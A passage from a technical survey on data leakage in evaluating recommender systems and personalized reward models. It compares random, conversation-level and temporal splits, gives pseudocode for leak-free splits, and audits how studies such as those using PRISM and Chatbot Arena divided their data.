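| Amazon music | +19.3% to +37.2% | +39.6% to +65.6% | 0% to +22.8% | −5.4% to +3.3% |
| Amazon electronics | +6.4% to +22.9% | −38.1% to +14.3% | −9.7% to +22.4% | −7.5% to +62.5% |

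In twelve of the sixteen combinations, some amounts of future data raised the hit rate and others lowered it. In the other four, no amount lowered it. However, every amount of future data lowered SASRec's NDCG on Yelp, by up to 29%. Because the effect of leakage varies in both direction and size, subtracting a standard amount would not correct a published figure.

Some of these percentages are based on few people. Amazon electronics has only 652 test users in that year, so a model with a 5% hit rate would have about 33 hits, and ten more hits would be a 30% improvement. Ji and colleagues averaged three runs with different seeds, which reduces the randomness from training but does not add test users.

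The added years also made the training sets much larger. On Amazon music, the last run trained on more than six times as many interactions as the first. Some of the gain may therefore come from having more data, and the same amount of extra data from before the test might have helped as much.

Future data also changed the models' ranking. On Amazon electronics, SASRec rose from last place with five years of data to second place with ten, while NeuMF fell from third place to last. With all ten years, SASRec recommended only 12 future products and NeuMF recommended 2,655. NeuMF may have lost some hits because these products took up places in its recommendations.

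Ji and colleagues' conclusion that comparing models on leaky data is "impractical and meaningless" seems too strong for their own results. SASRec came first in all six runs on MovieLens, and LightGCN in all six on Yelp. Most of the changes in rank were lower down. On the two Amazon data sets, however, first place switched back and forth between BPR and LightGCN.

### Patterns the model has already seen

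Hidasi and Czapp measured, without relying on accuracy, how much easier a split makes the test. They looked at item transitions, where a user views one item and then another, such as a phone and then a phone case. For three sets of online browsing data, they calculated what share of the transitions in the test set had also occurred in training, under both leave-one-out and a split by date, with test sets of the same size.

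In Rees46 and RetailRocket, a clearly larger share of the test transitions also appeared in the training data under leave-one-out. In the third data set, Coveo, the shares were similar. Coveo covers only 18 days, which Hidasi and Czapp think is too short for behaviour to change much. Rees46 covers about two months, so even a fairly short online-shopping log can produce the difference. Hidasi and Czapp did not measure how much these repeated transitions raised accuracy.

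### A baseline that nobody would use

Leakage can also distort a comparison by weakening the baseline. The simplest recommender ignores the user and suggests the most popular items, and 26% of the papers in Sun's review used it as a baseline. In practice, popularity always means recent popularity. A newspaper updates its bestseller list every week, and a shop may update its own every hour.

Most researchers rank items by popularity by counting how often each one appears in the whole training set, which gives one fixed ranking for a log that may cover ten years. For a user who made their last choice in year four, that ranking mixes items that are no longer popular with items that only became popular later. According to Sun, an earlier study found that a popularity ranking built the way a real site would build it scored at least 70% better than the fixed ranking on MovieLens. This gain comes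 from dropping both old data and future data, so it doesn't measure the effect of leakage alone.

Sun attributes the practice to a misguided attempt at fairness. Researchers want every model to learn from the same training set, so they treat popularity as a trained model and give it all the data. This makes popularity an unusually weak baseline, and a personalized model can beat it by a wide margin without being especially good.

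### Whether the split changes which model wins

In *Exploring Data Splitting Strategies for the Evaluation of Recommendation Models*, Meng, McCreadie and colleagues (2020) compared seven recommenders on two grocery-purchase data sets, Ta-Feng and Dunnhumby. They held out each customer's last item, each customer's last basket, or all purchases after a cut-off time shared by all customers. The models' ranking changed between splits on both data sets, and several of the swaps involved the best models. On Ta-Feng, Triple2Vec ranked first by NDCG when they held out the last item but third when they used the shared cut-off.

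With only seven models, the rankings could differ between splits by chance, so they also trained 230 variants of three of the models and compared the variants' rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau between pairs of splits ranged from 0.53 to 0.76, which means two splits agreed on which of two variants was better about 76% to 88% of the time.

The comparison between holding out the last item and holding out the last basket is especially relevant to conversations. If a researcher holds out only the last item, the customer's other purchases from that trip stay in training, much as a pair-level split leaves other pairs from the same conversation in training. Holding out the whole basket removes them. Triple2Vec, which was designed for shopping baskets, fell one or two places in the rankings with this change, on both data sets and both measures. It may have been using the rest of the basket to predict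 the last item, but Meng and colleagues did not test this explanation, and VBCAR, the other model built for groceries, did not fall in the same way.

Their results don't isolate the effect of leakage. Only for the global cut-off did they remove customers with fewer than 30 items or fewer than 10 baskets. On Ta-Feng, this filter and the cut-off together left 1,997 of 9,238 customers. The splits also differed in the amount of training data, and Hidasi and Czapp show that this alone can change how models rank. With a full training set, their neural model beat a simple method based on similar sessions by 5.7%, measured by how often the right item was in the top five. With only the last 14 days of training data, it did 29.6% worse than the simple method.

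Gusak and colleagues used eight data sets and trained about 320 variants of three neural models. For their reference test, they set a global cut-off and had the models predict each later interaction in turn from everything the user had done before it. They consider this test the closest to real use. They then checked how well other tests reproduced its ranking of the models. The table shows the average tau for NDCG over the eight data sets and the equivalent share of model pairs ranked in the same order.

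| What the model has to predict | Tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| One random item after the cut-off | 0.91 | about 96% |
| The user's last item after the cut-off | 0.83 | about 92% |
| The user's last item, no cut-off (leave-one-out) | 0.71 | about 86% |
| The user's first item after the cut-off | 0.62 | about 81% |
| All items after the cut-off as one group | 0.43 | about 72% |

Leave-one-out is the only test in the table that leaks, but the results of two leak-free tests agree even less with the reference. The choice of what to predict can therefore matter as much as the leak. A user's first item after the cut-off is unusual because it often follows a long break. On one data set, Zvuk, the median gap was 14 seconds between interactions but four days before the first item after the cut-off. When all later items are grouped together, the task is no longer to predict the next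 item.

Leave-one-out also did better at comparing the best versions of each model than at ranking all the variants. Gusak and colleagues found that it put the best versions in nearly the same order as the reference test. A leaky split may often correctly identify the best of several quite different models, but it is much less reliable for small differences between similar ones.

### Whether leaky splits give higher scores

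Leaky splits produced higher scores in some recommender comparisons and lower scores in others. Ji and colleagues mention an earlier comparison on four data sets in which random splits generally gave higher scores than a split by date. Meng and colleagues found that every model had a higher NDCG with the global cut-off than with leave-one-out on both data sets, but that the models' recall on Dunnhumby (the share of a customer's test items found in the top ten) was much lower with the global cut-off.

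These reversals mostly reflect a change in the test. Leave-one-out tests each customer on one item, whereas the cut-off left the average Dunnhumby customer with 78 test items. Having more correct items makes it easier to rank one near the top, but a list of ten cannot include all of them.

On Diginetica, a set of browsing sessions, Gusak and colleagues' best SASRec model reached an NDCG of 0.181 with leave-one-out and 0.154 when it predicted the last item after a cut-off. After they retrained it on the training and validation data together, leave-one-out no longer scored higher, at 0.157 against 0.161. On Amazon beauty products, leave-one-out stayed well ahead after retraining, at 0.065 against 0.037. The test items differ between the two splits, so neither comparison shows how much of the difference comes from leakage.

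On the beauty data, retraining with the validation period included raised the score on the reference test from 0.022 to 0.040. Without this step, a model evaluated with a split by date doesn't train on the most recent legitimate data, and a reader might mistake the resulting low score for the effect of removing a leak.

### Stable tastes and missing users

Mancino and colleagues accept random splits for what they call static matrix completion, where the task is to fill the gaps in a fixed table of users and items. For example, when a film service estimates how Ana would rate older films she hasn't seen, the order in which she rated the others hardly matters.

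Hidasi and Czapp's objection, described earlier, is that users' preferences keep shifting. They support it by counting the item transitions that appear for the first time each day. The number of new transitions per browsing sequence falls at first, then levels off at a fairly high value.

That is good evidence that behaviour keeps changing, but weaker evidence that tastes do. If a shop adds products every week, its data will contain new transitions even if its customers' tastes stay the same. The distinction makes little difference for leakage between users. Even if Ana has loved thrillers all her life, a real system in 2019 could not have had data showing which thriller would become popular in 2021.

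The main practical complaint about a single cut-off date is that it leaves many users out. Anyone who stopped using the service before the date has no test data. When Gusak and colleagues put the last 10% of interactions in the test set, only 10% to 44% of users had any interactions in it, depending on the data set, compared with all users under leave-one-out. Having fewer test users makes it harder to tell a real difference from chance. The remaining users were also all active late in the log and may differ from those who left.

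Gusak and colleagues reply that making a test larger does not improve it if the task is unrealistic, and that the right data set can avoid the problem. On Zvuk, the last 10% of interactions covered eight days and still included about 8,400 users. An earlier cut-off also keeps more users in the test, but it lengthens the test period. On Amazon beauty products, increasing the test set from 10% to 20% of interactions raised the number of test users from about 6,100 to 10,200 and lengthened the test period from 71 days to 138. On one of the older MovieLens data sets, no reasonable cut-off date works well, because the last 10% of interactions are spread over 790 of its 1,038 days.

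Sun suggests dividing the whole log into windows, such as months, and testing each user in the window that contains their last interaction, so users who left early are still tested. The model may learn from everything in earlier windows. This takes more computation, because researchers have to retrain or update the model for every window. Data can also leak within a window unless the model learns only from earlier ones. Sun admits that the model has less data to learn from at each point, so nearly every user starts to look like a new one. Real systems face this problem too, but it makes the results noisier.

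All of these methods depend on accurate timestamps. Hidasi and Czapp found that in one MovieLens data set, 27% of ratings had the same timestamp as another rating by the same user. The file was also sorted by item number, so the "last" film in a user's history could be the one with the highest number.

### What carries over to preference models

Ben's later choices could affect Ana's list because they had watched the same films. Preference data mostly lacks this connection. People write their own prompts, and a chatbot usually generates new replies even when two people ask the same question, so Ben's later choices will rarely involve a reply that Ana also judged. Leakage from other users' later behaviour is therefore probably much weaker in preference data. This is an inference from how the data sets were built, and nobody seems to have run a version of Ji and colleagues' experiment on personalized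 preference models.

The ready-made opening prompts in Community Alignment are an exception, because different people judged the same responses to them. If the training data includes other people's later choices, the model can learn which of those responses is generally popular. But these prompts are so rare that even a ten-point gain on them would add 0.2 points to overall accuracy.

Chatbots are more likely to play the role of shared films, because Verhoeven and colleagues' results on PRISM suggest that reward models favour the style of certain chatbots. If a new chatbot joins Chatbot Arena in March and becomes a favourite by June, a model trained on June votes could predict a choice from the chatbot's first week by recognizing a style that later voters liked. This is much less of a risk in PRISM, because it covers such a short period.

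Recommenders' scores fell partly because they choose from a whole catalogue and could recommend films that didn't exist yet. A preference model can't make this mistake because it only chooses between two replies that the user saw. A leak is therefore more likely to raise its accuracy, although later data can still mislead it if people's tastes have changed.

The finding that leakage can change the ranking of models probably transfers best to preference models, because it doesn't depend on shared items. Like recommender systems, preference models differ in how well they can use leaked information, so testing two of them on the same leaky split doesn't make the comparison fair. When the reported lead is about one point, leakage could determine which model appears better.

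## Building conversation-level and temporal splits

To test how well a model predicts a user's choices in new conversations, an evaluator lets it learn from the user's earlier conversations and scores it on whole later ones. This keeps neighbouring pairs and the user's later ratings out of the profile. The split requires knowing which conversation each pair came from and when that conversation took place, so the evaluator should start from the original data rather than a list of pairs.

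### The steps in order

The evaluator first labels every pair with its user, conversation, turn and time. If the dataset lists the pairs without these labels, the evaluator may be able to rebuild the conversations from the prompts. In PRISM, any prompt that begins with an opening prompt and one of the responses to it probably belongs to the same conversation as that opening prompt. This doesn't work if the prompts leave out the earlier turns, and it can't recover missing dates.

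The evaluator next groups the pairs by conversation, so that all pairs from all turns of a conversation fall on the same side of the split. The evaluator also links conversations whose opening prompts match, using the duplicate search described earlier. If the claim is about unfamiliar prompts, linked conversations must also stay on the same side. Otherwise, marking the repeats is enough.

The evaluator then sorts each user's conversations by start time and assigns whole conversations to three sets. The last 30% or so become the target set, the 20% before them become the validation set, and the rest form the context set. The percentages should apply to conversations, because a cut at 70% of the pairs will usually split a conversation.

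Some conversations or duplicate groups will still straddle the boundary. If a user opens a chat in March and returns to it in June, after the first target conversation has begun, the evaluator can keep the March turns and delete the June ones. Duplicate groups are harder to handle. In a random split, the evaluator can move the whole group to one side, but in a temporal split, moving the early copy into the target set would mean predicting it from later choices, and moving the late copy into the context set would put later ratings in the profile. The evaluator therefore has to delete one of the copies.

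The shared part of the model must not train on the target conversations either, including pairs that a quality filter discards. If the filter keeps only A–C from a turn, training on every pair outside the target set would include A–B and B–C, which reveal the preference between A and C. Excluding whole conversations by their identifiers prevents this.

Finally, the evaluator rebuilds everything derived from the user's history, such as personas, memories, learned weights and average ratings, using only the context set. In outline:

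```
for each user:
    sort conversations by start time; n = number of conversations
    if n < 3: exclude the user, record why, and continue
    target     = last round(0.3 * n) conversations
    validation = round(0.2 * n) conversations before those
    context    = all earlier conversations
    cutoff     = start time of first target conversation
    for each conversation c in context and validation:
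        delete any turns of c after cutoff
        if claim is "unfamiliar prompts" and c matches a target prompt:
            delete c

check for overlap; save the pair IDs in each part
train shared model on context sets of seen users
for each user:
    choose settings using context and validation
    build final profile from context
    score it once on target
```

After choosing the settings, the evaluator may add the validation conversations to the context set and rebuild the profile. This gives the model the user's most recent legitimate data, which a deployed system would have. The evaluator has to do this for every model in the comparison or for none.

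Four checks catch most mistakes:

- No conversation or turn identifier should appear on both sides.
- Neither response in a target pair should appear in the user's context set, even inside a prompt. Stock refusals may match by chance, so someone should read the matches.
- The last context turn should come before the first target turn.
- Deleting the target conversations from the disk and rebuilding the profiles should leave the profiles unchanged. This requires fixed random seeds or a language model that always picks its most likely next word.

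The evaluator should save the list of pairs in each part of the split, because a random seed is an unreliable record of it. Cai and colleagues explain in the instructions for their public code that each training run splits the users and samples at random, and that anyone evaluating a saved model must use the same seed. With a different seed, the shared model would already have trained on about a quarter of the new test samples, because half the users were in the seen group and half of each seen user's data was used for training.

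### One user under three splits

Suppose Ana took part in a study like PRISM. She held six conversations, and her ratings produced 40 pairs, which is close to the PRISM average. The opening turn had three responses in two of her conversations and four responses in the rest.

| Conversation | Date | Subject | Opening pairs | Later pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 November | Holiday plans | 6 | 2 | 8 |
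| 2 | 20 November | Letter to her landlord | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 22 November | Religion in schools | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 27 November | Caring for a parent | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 27 November | Letter to her landlord, again | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 6 | 29 November | Abortion | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The evaluator wants to test on about 30% of this data. The three kinds of split might give these target sets:

| Split | Target set | Left for context and validation | Remaining overlap |
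|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-level, random | 12 pairs: 3, 2, 1, 2, 3 and 1 from conversations 1 to 6 | 28 pairs from all six conversations | Every target pair has neighbours in the context set |
| Conversation-level, random | Conversations 1 and 4, 15 pairs | 25 pairs from conversations 2, 3, 5 and 6 | Ratings made after the target choices |
| Temporal, by conversation | Conversations 5 and 6, 13 pairs | 27 pairs from conversations 1 to 4 | The earlier landlord letter |

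A random draw will almost always produce overlap like that in the first row. Even for a target pair from conversation 3, the smallest, there is less than a 1% chance that all four of its neighbours are also in the target set.

Under the temporal split, conversation 4 would be the validation set, giving 20 context pairs, 7 validation pairs and 13 target pairs. If the claim is about unfamiliar prompts, the evaluator also has to delete one of the two landlord letter conversations. Deleting conversation 2 reduces the context set from 20 pairs to 13, while deleting conversation 5 reduces the target set from 13 to 6. With so few target pairs per user, deleting the earlier copy is usually better, but the non-personalized baseline should then be scored on the same target pairs.

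A common mistake is to sort the pairs by date and put the first 70% in the context and validation sets. Those 28 pairs include all 27 from conversations 1 to 4 and one from the opening turn of conversation 5. If that last pair ranks A over B, a copying baseline can predict that A beats C and D and that B loses to both. If all rankings are equally likely beforehand, each of those four predictions has a two-in-three chance of being right. With a random guess on C against D, the baseline would get about 63% of the remaining five opening pairs right on average from one leaked label.

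The mix of pairs in the target set also differs between splits. Opening pairs make up 75% of Ana's data but 69% of her last two conversations. Later responses in PRISM are more alike, which probably makes the choices between them harder to predict. If a model gets 68% of opening pairs and 56% of later ones right, its expected accuracy is 65.0% on a random sample of her pairs and 64.3% on her last two conversations. This 0.7-point drop would occur without any leakage, so an evaluator who compares splits should report opening and later turns separately.

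### Choosing which conversations to hold out

| Split | Blocks | Lets through | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random conversations | Labels and transcripts from the test conversation | The user's later ratings; moods shared by conversations in one sitting | Fewer distinct topics in the context set |
| Latest conversations | The above, plus the user's own later ratings | Other users' later choices; same-sitting effects at the boundary | Only one possible split per user; the topics may change |
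| One global date | Later ratings from every user | Same-sitting effects, if the date cuts through a sitting | Users whose data is all on one side |
| Rolling cut-offs | The user's own later ratings, and other users' too if the shared model is also dated | Same-sitting effects | Several profiles per user; uneven context sizes |
| Latest conversations with a gap | Same-sitting effects and quick retries | Other users' later choices; older repeats | Recent context that a real system might have |

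None of these removes repeated prompts without the duplicate search.

Holding out random conversations is reasonable if the data covers a short period and the user's tastes are stable. It also lets the evaluator repeat the test with different splits. There are 15 ways to choose two of Ana's six conversations, and averaging over several of them makes the result depend less on whether a particular pair is easy. However, for every choice except conversations 5 and 6, the context set includes at least one conversation that took place after a held-out one.

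Holding out the latest conversations involves no such averaging, so the order of a participant's conversations can affect the result. If a PRISM participant left the two controversial conversations until last, the target set would contain only controversial subjects and the context set none. The lower accuracy would be real, but it would measure the harder task of applying a profile learned on holidays and values to politics. Holding out the second conversation of each of PRISM's three types balances the subjects, but some target conversations would then come before some of the context. Rolling cut-offs avoid this because the model predicts each target conversation from only the conversations before it.

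#### A single date for everyone

Splitting at a global date most closely matches launching a model and observing how it performs, and recommender-system research gives good reasons to prefer it when users share items. It works poorly for a study like PRISM, where people take part briefly and at different times. If data collection lasts 30 days and each participant finishes within three, a single date divides the conversations of only about one participant in ten. Everyone else has either no target set or no context set.

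The evaluator can still use the people on each side of the date by training the shared model on participants who finished before it and treating those who started after it as unseen users. For each unseen user, the early conversations form the context set and the late ones form the target set. Everything the model learns then precedes everything it predicts, and few people are left out. But the resulting accuracy applies only to unseen users, not to people whose data trained the shared model.

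#### Rolling cut-offs

Rolling cut-offs get more test pairs out of a short history. The model predicts Ana's conversation 3 from conversations 1 and 2, then conversation 4 from the first three, and so on. This gives 25 target pairs instead of 13. It also shows whether accuracy improves as the model learns more about her.

This requires building four profiles for Ana instead of one, which takes little compute for a model with two weights per user but a lot for a written persona. Ryan and colleagues run ten trials to find good reasoning about a user and ten more to choose examples. Cai and colleagues found this method so slow that they scored it on only a random quarter of each user's test data. If the shared model's training data included Ana's, the evaluator also has to retrain that model at each cut-off. Testing on users who weren't in the training data avoids this retraining.

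The four predictions should be reported separately, not averaged together, because the first uses 15 context pairs and the last uses 34. On Chatbot Arena, Ryan and colleagues found that SynthesizeMe's accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each extra context pair. They saw no similar improvement on PRISM and suspect that extra pairs there mostly come from longer conversations about the same topic. If so, the number of context conversations matters at least as much as the number of pairs, and a table of results should give both.

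#### Leaving a gap

Ana held conversations 4 and 5 on the same afternoon, so a passing mood could have affected both. The evaluator can leave out conversation 4, or require at least a day between the last context conversation and the first target conversation. The dialogue-act experiments support this, since excluding a test example's nearest neighbours removed most of the copying.

For many products, though, a gap is too strict. A chatbot that updates Ana's profile after every conversation would have her choices from earlier that afternoon. A one-day gap is right for a product that updates profiles overnight.

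The gap also removes useful data. Without conversation 4, Ana has seven fewer context pairs. If the 0.8-point figure from Chatbot Arena applied to her, accuracy would fall by more than five points from the loss of data alone. To test whether the recent conversation was more useful than an older one, an evaluator should instead compare two context sets of equal size, one without conversation 4 and one without an older conversation.

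#### Small histories

Any temporal split works poorly for users who have little data. In the Chatbot Arena part of PersonalRewardBench, only about 270 pairs would probably be targets for the 89 test users. Ryan and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of ±5 to 6 points for their fine-tuned models on this data, so a difference of one or two points between splits would be too small to detect.

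The problem is worse for validation. A fifth of the median PRISM user's 22 pairs is about four pairs, so a candidate profile can get only five different scores. With ten candidates, ties are inevitable, and luck will decide many of the choices. It is often better to choose settings using other users' data. Ryan and colleagues do this for model architecture and training settings, using 65 separate PRISM users. SynthesizeMe still selects its reasoning and examples with each user's own validation pairs.

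### How published studies split their data

Several studies describe their splits without identifying the unit, so readers can't tell which claim the accuracy supports. This omission isn't evidence of a mistake.

Ryan and colleagues are unusually explicit about splitting by time. They divide people into 40% training users, 10% validation users and 50% test users, then sort each person's conversations by date "to avoid leakage". The first 50% of each person's conversations become training preferences, the next 20% validation preferences and the last 30% target preferences. The training and validation preferences together make up the context set.

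This could mean 50% of the conversations or 50% of the preference pairs. The two are the same for Chatbot Arena, because each conversation has one pair. They differ for PRISM, whose published counts after filtering are 16,705 pairs, 10,935 distinct prompts and 3,897 conversations from 720 users. If each distinct prompt is one turn and a cut by pair is equally likely to fall between any two consecutive pairs from a user, it would fall between two conversations about 20% of the time, between two turns of one conversation 44% of the time, and within a single turn 36% of the time.

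Even then, the leakage would be limited, because at most one conversation per user could fall on both sides of the cut before the target set. That would probably affect two or three of the user's seven or so target pairs. The context would contain only the earlier part of that conversation, so the model couldn't use a later transcript to tell which opening response won.

SynthesizeMe would gain little from a conversation split between the context and target sets. It writes its persona and picks its examples from the first 50% of the data and uses the next 20% only to choose among candidates, so the pairs next to the target set never reach the judge's prompt. Some competing methods could gain more. Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which predicts new choices directly from a list of old ones, receives all the context pairs when it predicts, and the ordinary fine-tuned reward model trains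 on them. If the data were split by pair, the leak might make SynthesizeMe's advantage look smaller than it is.

Another baseline, Variational Preference Learning (VPL), turns a sample of a user's labelled pairs into a vector that describes the user. Ryan and colleagues draw this sample at random from earlier in the current conversation "or other user conversations". Sampling this way can support a claim about the next turn, but not one about new conversations. If they used the same rule when scoring the target pairs, VPL's task was easier than SynthesizeMe's. VPL scored about 58% on PRISM with both of the smaller language models, compared with 52% and 55% for the best SynthesizeMe judges of the same sizes. The sampling rule is only one possible reason for the gap, because VPL was also fine-tuned, while the judges were only prompted.

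The filtering problem described above may apply to the ordinary reward models. Ryan and colleagues trained them on all the unfiltered data outside the test users' target sets. This data could have included discarded pairs from target conversations if they defined the target sets after filtering. They plausibly defined them before filtering, since they divided the users before the later filters. *P-GenRM* uses the same benchmark, so the same question applies to it.

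#### LoRe and the studies that follow it

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used PRISM to test LoRe, the model whose public code had the formatting leak described in the first section. They kept participants with at least six dialogues and divided them at random into 643 seen and 643 unseen users. They used half of each user's "interactions" for training and half for testing, and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits.

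The paper doesn't define "interaction", but its counts strongly suggest about one example per dialogue. Seen users averaged 3.84 training examples, which implies fewer than eight examples per person in total. These users averaged seven dialogues, and using every pair would have given them around 40 examples. If there were exactly one example per dialogue, no conversation could appear in both training and test, and this would be a random conversation-level split in practice. The evaluation would still mix earlier and later conversations across training and test, and leave about four test examples per person.

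Bose and colleagues used two other data sets with clearer units. PersonalLLM has simulated users whose tastes are mixtures of ten reward models. Each user contributes only one pair per prompt, made up of their best and worst responses. The data set is split by prompt, with 9,402 for training and 1,000 for testing, so pairs from the same prompt can't appear in both sets.

In Reddit TLDR, paid workers compared two summaries of a Reddit post. Bose and colleagues kept 40 workers with an average of 4,000 pairs each, put half of each worker's pairs in the test set, and sampled 100 or 150 of the rest for training. This is a pair-level split, so if a worker judged several pairs for the same post, some could be in the training sample and others in the test set. But a pair-level split does much less harm when the training sample is a tiny part of the user's data. With 100 training pairs, any particular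 pair from the same post as a test pair has only a 2.5% chance of being in the training sample.

Cai and colleagues follow LoRe's setup, keeping 1,287 PRISM users and dividing each person's data equally between training and testing. Their code instructions refer to randomly split "samples", which could be pairs, turns or dialogues. If they took one sample per dialogue, no conversation appears in both sets. If they used every pair, a test pair from a typical seven-pair conversation would have another pair from the same conversation in training 98% of the time. LoRe's setup makes one sample per dialogue plausible, but their description fits both readings.

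They also used held-out evaluation to choose the number of training epochs (passes through the data). If that evaluation used the test half, the reported accuracy would partly reflect choosing the epoch count that scored best on the test data, regardless of the unit they split by.

The table adds three studies from earlier sections for comparison.

| Study | Data | Unit that stays whole | Order within a user |
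|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | Conversation, since each has one pair | By time, 50/20/30 |
| Ryan and colleagues | PRISM | Unclear: the cuts may count conversations or pairs | By time, 50/20/30 |
| Bose and colleagues | PRISM | Unstated; about one example per dialogue | Random halves |
| Bose and colleagues | Reddit TLDR | Pair | Halves, then a random training sample |
| Bose and colleagues | PersonalLLM | Prompt | None; the users are simulated |
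| Cai and colleagues | PRISM | Unstated | Random halves |
| Verhoeven and colleagues, main experiment | PRISM and Community Alignment | User | None; each user is on one side |
| Eldagla and colleagues | PRISM | Turn | Not by time |
| *Using Context Is Not Enough* | Two simulated users | Prompt | None |

Bose and colleagues report 71.0% accuracy for LoRe on PRISM, while Cai and colleagues report 63.0%, even though the two studies describe almost the same split. Both kept users with at least six dialogues, halved the users, halved each user's data and averaged results over 20 random splits. The pretrained reward model that both started from scored 58.0% in one study and 59.5% in the other, so the test pairs were probably about equally hard for it. Most of the eight-point difference therefore appeared after training. It could come from how they built the pairs, how they divided them or how they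 trained the model, but the papers don't give enough detail to tell which. A published file listing the user, conversation, turn and side of the split for every pair would at least let readers check the first two.

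## Testing a reported result for leakage

The same tests work for published and internal results. Some questions about leakage can be answered from the paper or its data files, and the rest require experiments. The easiest experiments need only the model's test predictions and a list of its training pairs, but the most informative ones require retraining the model.

### What to check in the paper

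The first step is to find which unit the researchers kept whole when they split the data. General phrases about held-out data don't identify it. Bose and colleagues, for instance, report accuracy on "unseen response pairs", but A against C counts as an unseen pair even if the training set contains A against B and B against C.

If a paper doesn't name the unit it split by, its counts may narrow it down. *PEBS* (2026), which adjusts reward scores for differences between raters, is a good example of what to publish. It trained its base reward model on 21,474 PRISM pairs from 1,113 people and tested it on 5,402 pairs from another 278. That is about 19 pairs per person, or roughly one per turn, so *PEBS* evidently didn't use every pair from the opening turns. Since no person is in both sets, no conversation can be split between them. The model's accuracy of 64.0% is therefore a useful reference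 for how well a non-personalized model predicts the choices of people it wasn't trained on.

The next check is time order. *SplitLight* (2026), a tool for inspecting recommender data, reports how far the training and test periods overlap and what share of test items leakage affects. With leave-one-out evaluation on the Diginetica browsing data, the two periods overlap completely and leakage affects 89% of test items. That share doesn't measure how much a model's score changes, though, because leaked data can raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

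The paper should also explain which conversations went into each user's profile and what the researchers did about repeated prompts. A single overlap score can't replace these details. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025), a study of models that predict how far posts or papers will spread, reported a slightly higher overall leakage score for a split by time than for a random split on three data sets. The time split deliberately kept items that continued past the cutoff, because a real forecaster would have data on them too.

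The last check is whether all the models in a comparison were evaluated on the same examples and scored the same way. On Chatbot Arena, *PerSPL* pools the test pairs for two of its baselines and averages over users for the other methods. One of those two baselines also skips long examples, so it is scored on 555 of the 571 test pairs. The paper reports these differences, so readers can set aside the comparisons with those two baselines.

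### Retraining under stricter splits

The most direct test is to train the same model several times and change only which related pairs it can learn from. The test pairs and the amount of training data should stay the same.

Take Ana's fourth conversation, about caring for a parent. Its opening turn produced six pairs and its later turn produced one. An auditor could reserve A–C and B–D as test pairs and give the model 20 of Ana's other pairs each time:

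| Split | From the tested turn | From the later turn | From other conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-level | 4 | 1 | 15, from any date |
| Turn-level | 0 | 1 | 19, from any date |
| Conversation-level | 0 | 0 | 20, from any date |
| Temporal | 0 | 0 | 20, all from conversations 1 to 3 |

The auditor repeats this for other users and conversations, and retrains the shared part of the model for each row. Neither harder topics nor a smaller training set can explain a drop between rows, because the test pairs and the number of training pairs stay the same. The training sets aren't perfectly matched, since four pairs from one turn contain less independent information than four from different conversations, but this puts the leaky split at a disadvantage.

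A drop from the first row to the second suggests that the model was using other pairs from the same turn. A drop at the next step could mean that the model was using the transcript or a passing mood, but it could also mean that the model lost Ana's only choices on that topic. If the claim is about predicting the next turn, using those choices is legitimate.

A drop at the last step means her later ratings helped. This will happen if her taste changed, so real drift and leakage from the future are hard to separate. For a claim about future conversations, the temporal score is the right one either way. To check whether drift is plausible, the auditor can borrow a comparison from *SPRInG* (2026), a study of models that learn to write like a particular user. It divided each user's history into five periods and found that the change from first to last was larger than random variation within the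 same history. For preferences, the auditor could measure how often users chose the shorter reply early and late in their histories, then compare that difference with the difference between random halves of the same histories.

Comparing random and temporal splits at one cutoff date isn't enough to test for leakage, because the difference can depend on the date. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compared the two splits for three models that predict ad clicks. It measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a clicked item above an unclicked one. At one cutoff, AUC was about 0.014 higher with the random split for every model. At another, the difference was less than 0.001 in either direction.

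The same study shows how a change in the test data can look like leakage. At the first cutoff, log loss (a penalty for confident wrong predictions) was about 5% higher on the future day than under the random split. After the researchers adjusted for the different click rates in the two test sets, the gap fell to under 2%.

The auditor should also choose the model's settings separately for each split, using validation data separated from the training data in the same way as the test data. Otherwise, leakage into the validation set may lead the auditor to choose settings that encourage memorization. When Eldagla and colleagues trained LoRe on Community Alignment, it reached 99.5% accuracy on the training pairs but only 61% on pairs from held-out turns. Their own model, with different penalties, reached 72.5% and 67%. If they had used a pair-level split to choose between the two, LoRe might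 have looked better because of its memorization.

#### The code-survival study

Software research has an example of scores falling as the split becomes stricter. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, studied 32.5 million lines from 120 projects and trained models to predict which lines developers would remove soonest. A line counted as removed if it disappeared with its file or in a large edit. The models were scored by concordance, the share of pairs of lines that a model ranks in the right order, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

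An early version of the model scored 0.92 on a related measure. Gurov didn't believe it, because nothing in the other analyses could explain such accurate predictions. The next step was to take the lines written in one half-year and divide them between training and test in several ways:

| What separates training from test | Concordance for removal |
|---|---|
| Different files | 0.83 |
| Different commits (batches of changes saved together) or directories | about 0.75 |
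| Time: training on earlier lines only | 0.72 |

The training and test sets shared outcomes. Developers add many lines in one commit and often delete them together later. When one commit changes several files, a file-level split can put some of its lines in training and others in the test set. The model can then learn what happened to the training lines and apply it to the test lines. The usual explanation, that the model had information from the future, doesn't apply here because every input was known when the line was written.

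Gurov first blamed shared deletions, because 44% of the lines deleted within a year disappeared in 100 large deletions. But keeping all the lines from each deletion on one side of the split lowered concordance only to 0.77. Keeping commits together lowered it slightly further, even though deletions still crossed the split, so Gurov concluded that the shared commit mattered more. The two figures are close, so this explanation is less certain than the drop.

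The first drop in the table is also better evidence of leakage than the second. The file and commit splits both used half of the same half-year for training, while the time split changed the training period and probably the amount of data. The time split's score also ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 across five cutoffs, and the table shows only the highest. Holding out whole projects gave the lowest score, but it tests whether a model works on unfamiliar projects, much as holding out whole users tests a preference model on people it hasn't seen.

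The size of the leak also depended on what the model had to predict. For small local edits, concordance fell by about 0.06 between the file and time splits, compared with 0.11 for removals. An auditor therefore can't correct the score on one task by subtracting the leak measured on another.

#### The missing experiment on preference models

No published study seems to run one personalized reward model under several of these within-user splits. Eldagla and colleagues come closest to testing the personalized part on its own. They held out whole turns in Community Alignment, then removed every user's private weights from the trained model. Accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, well within the noise.

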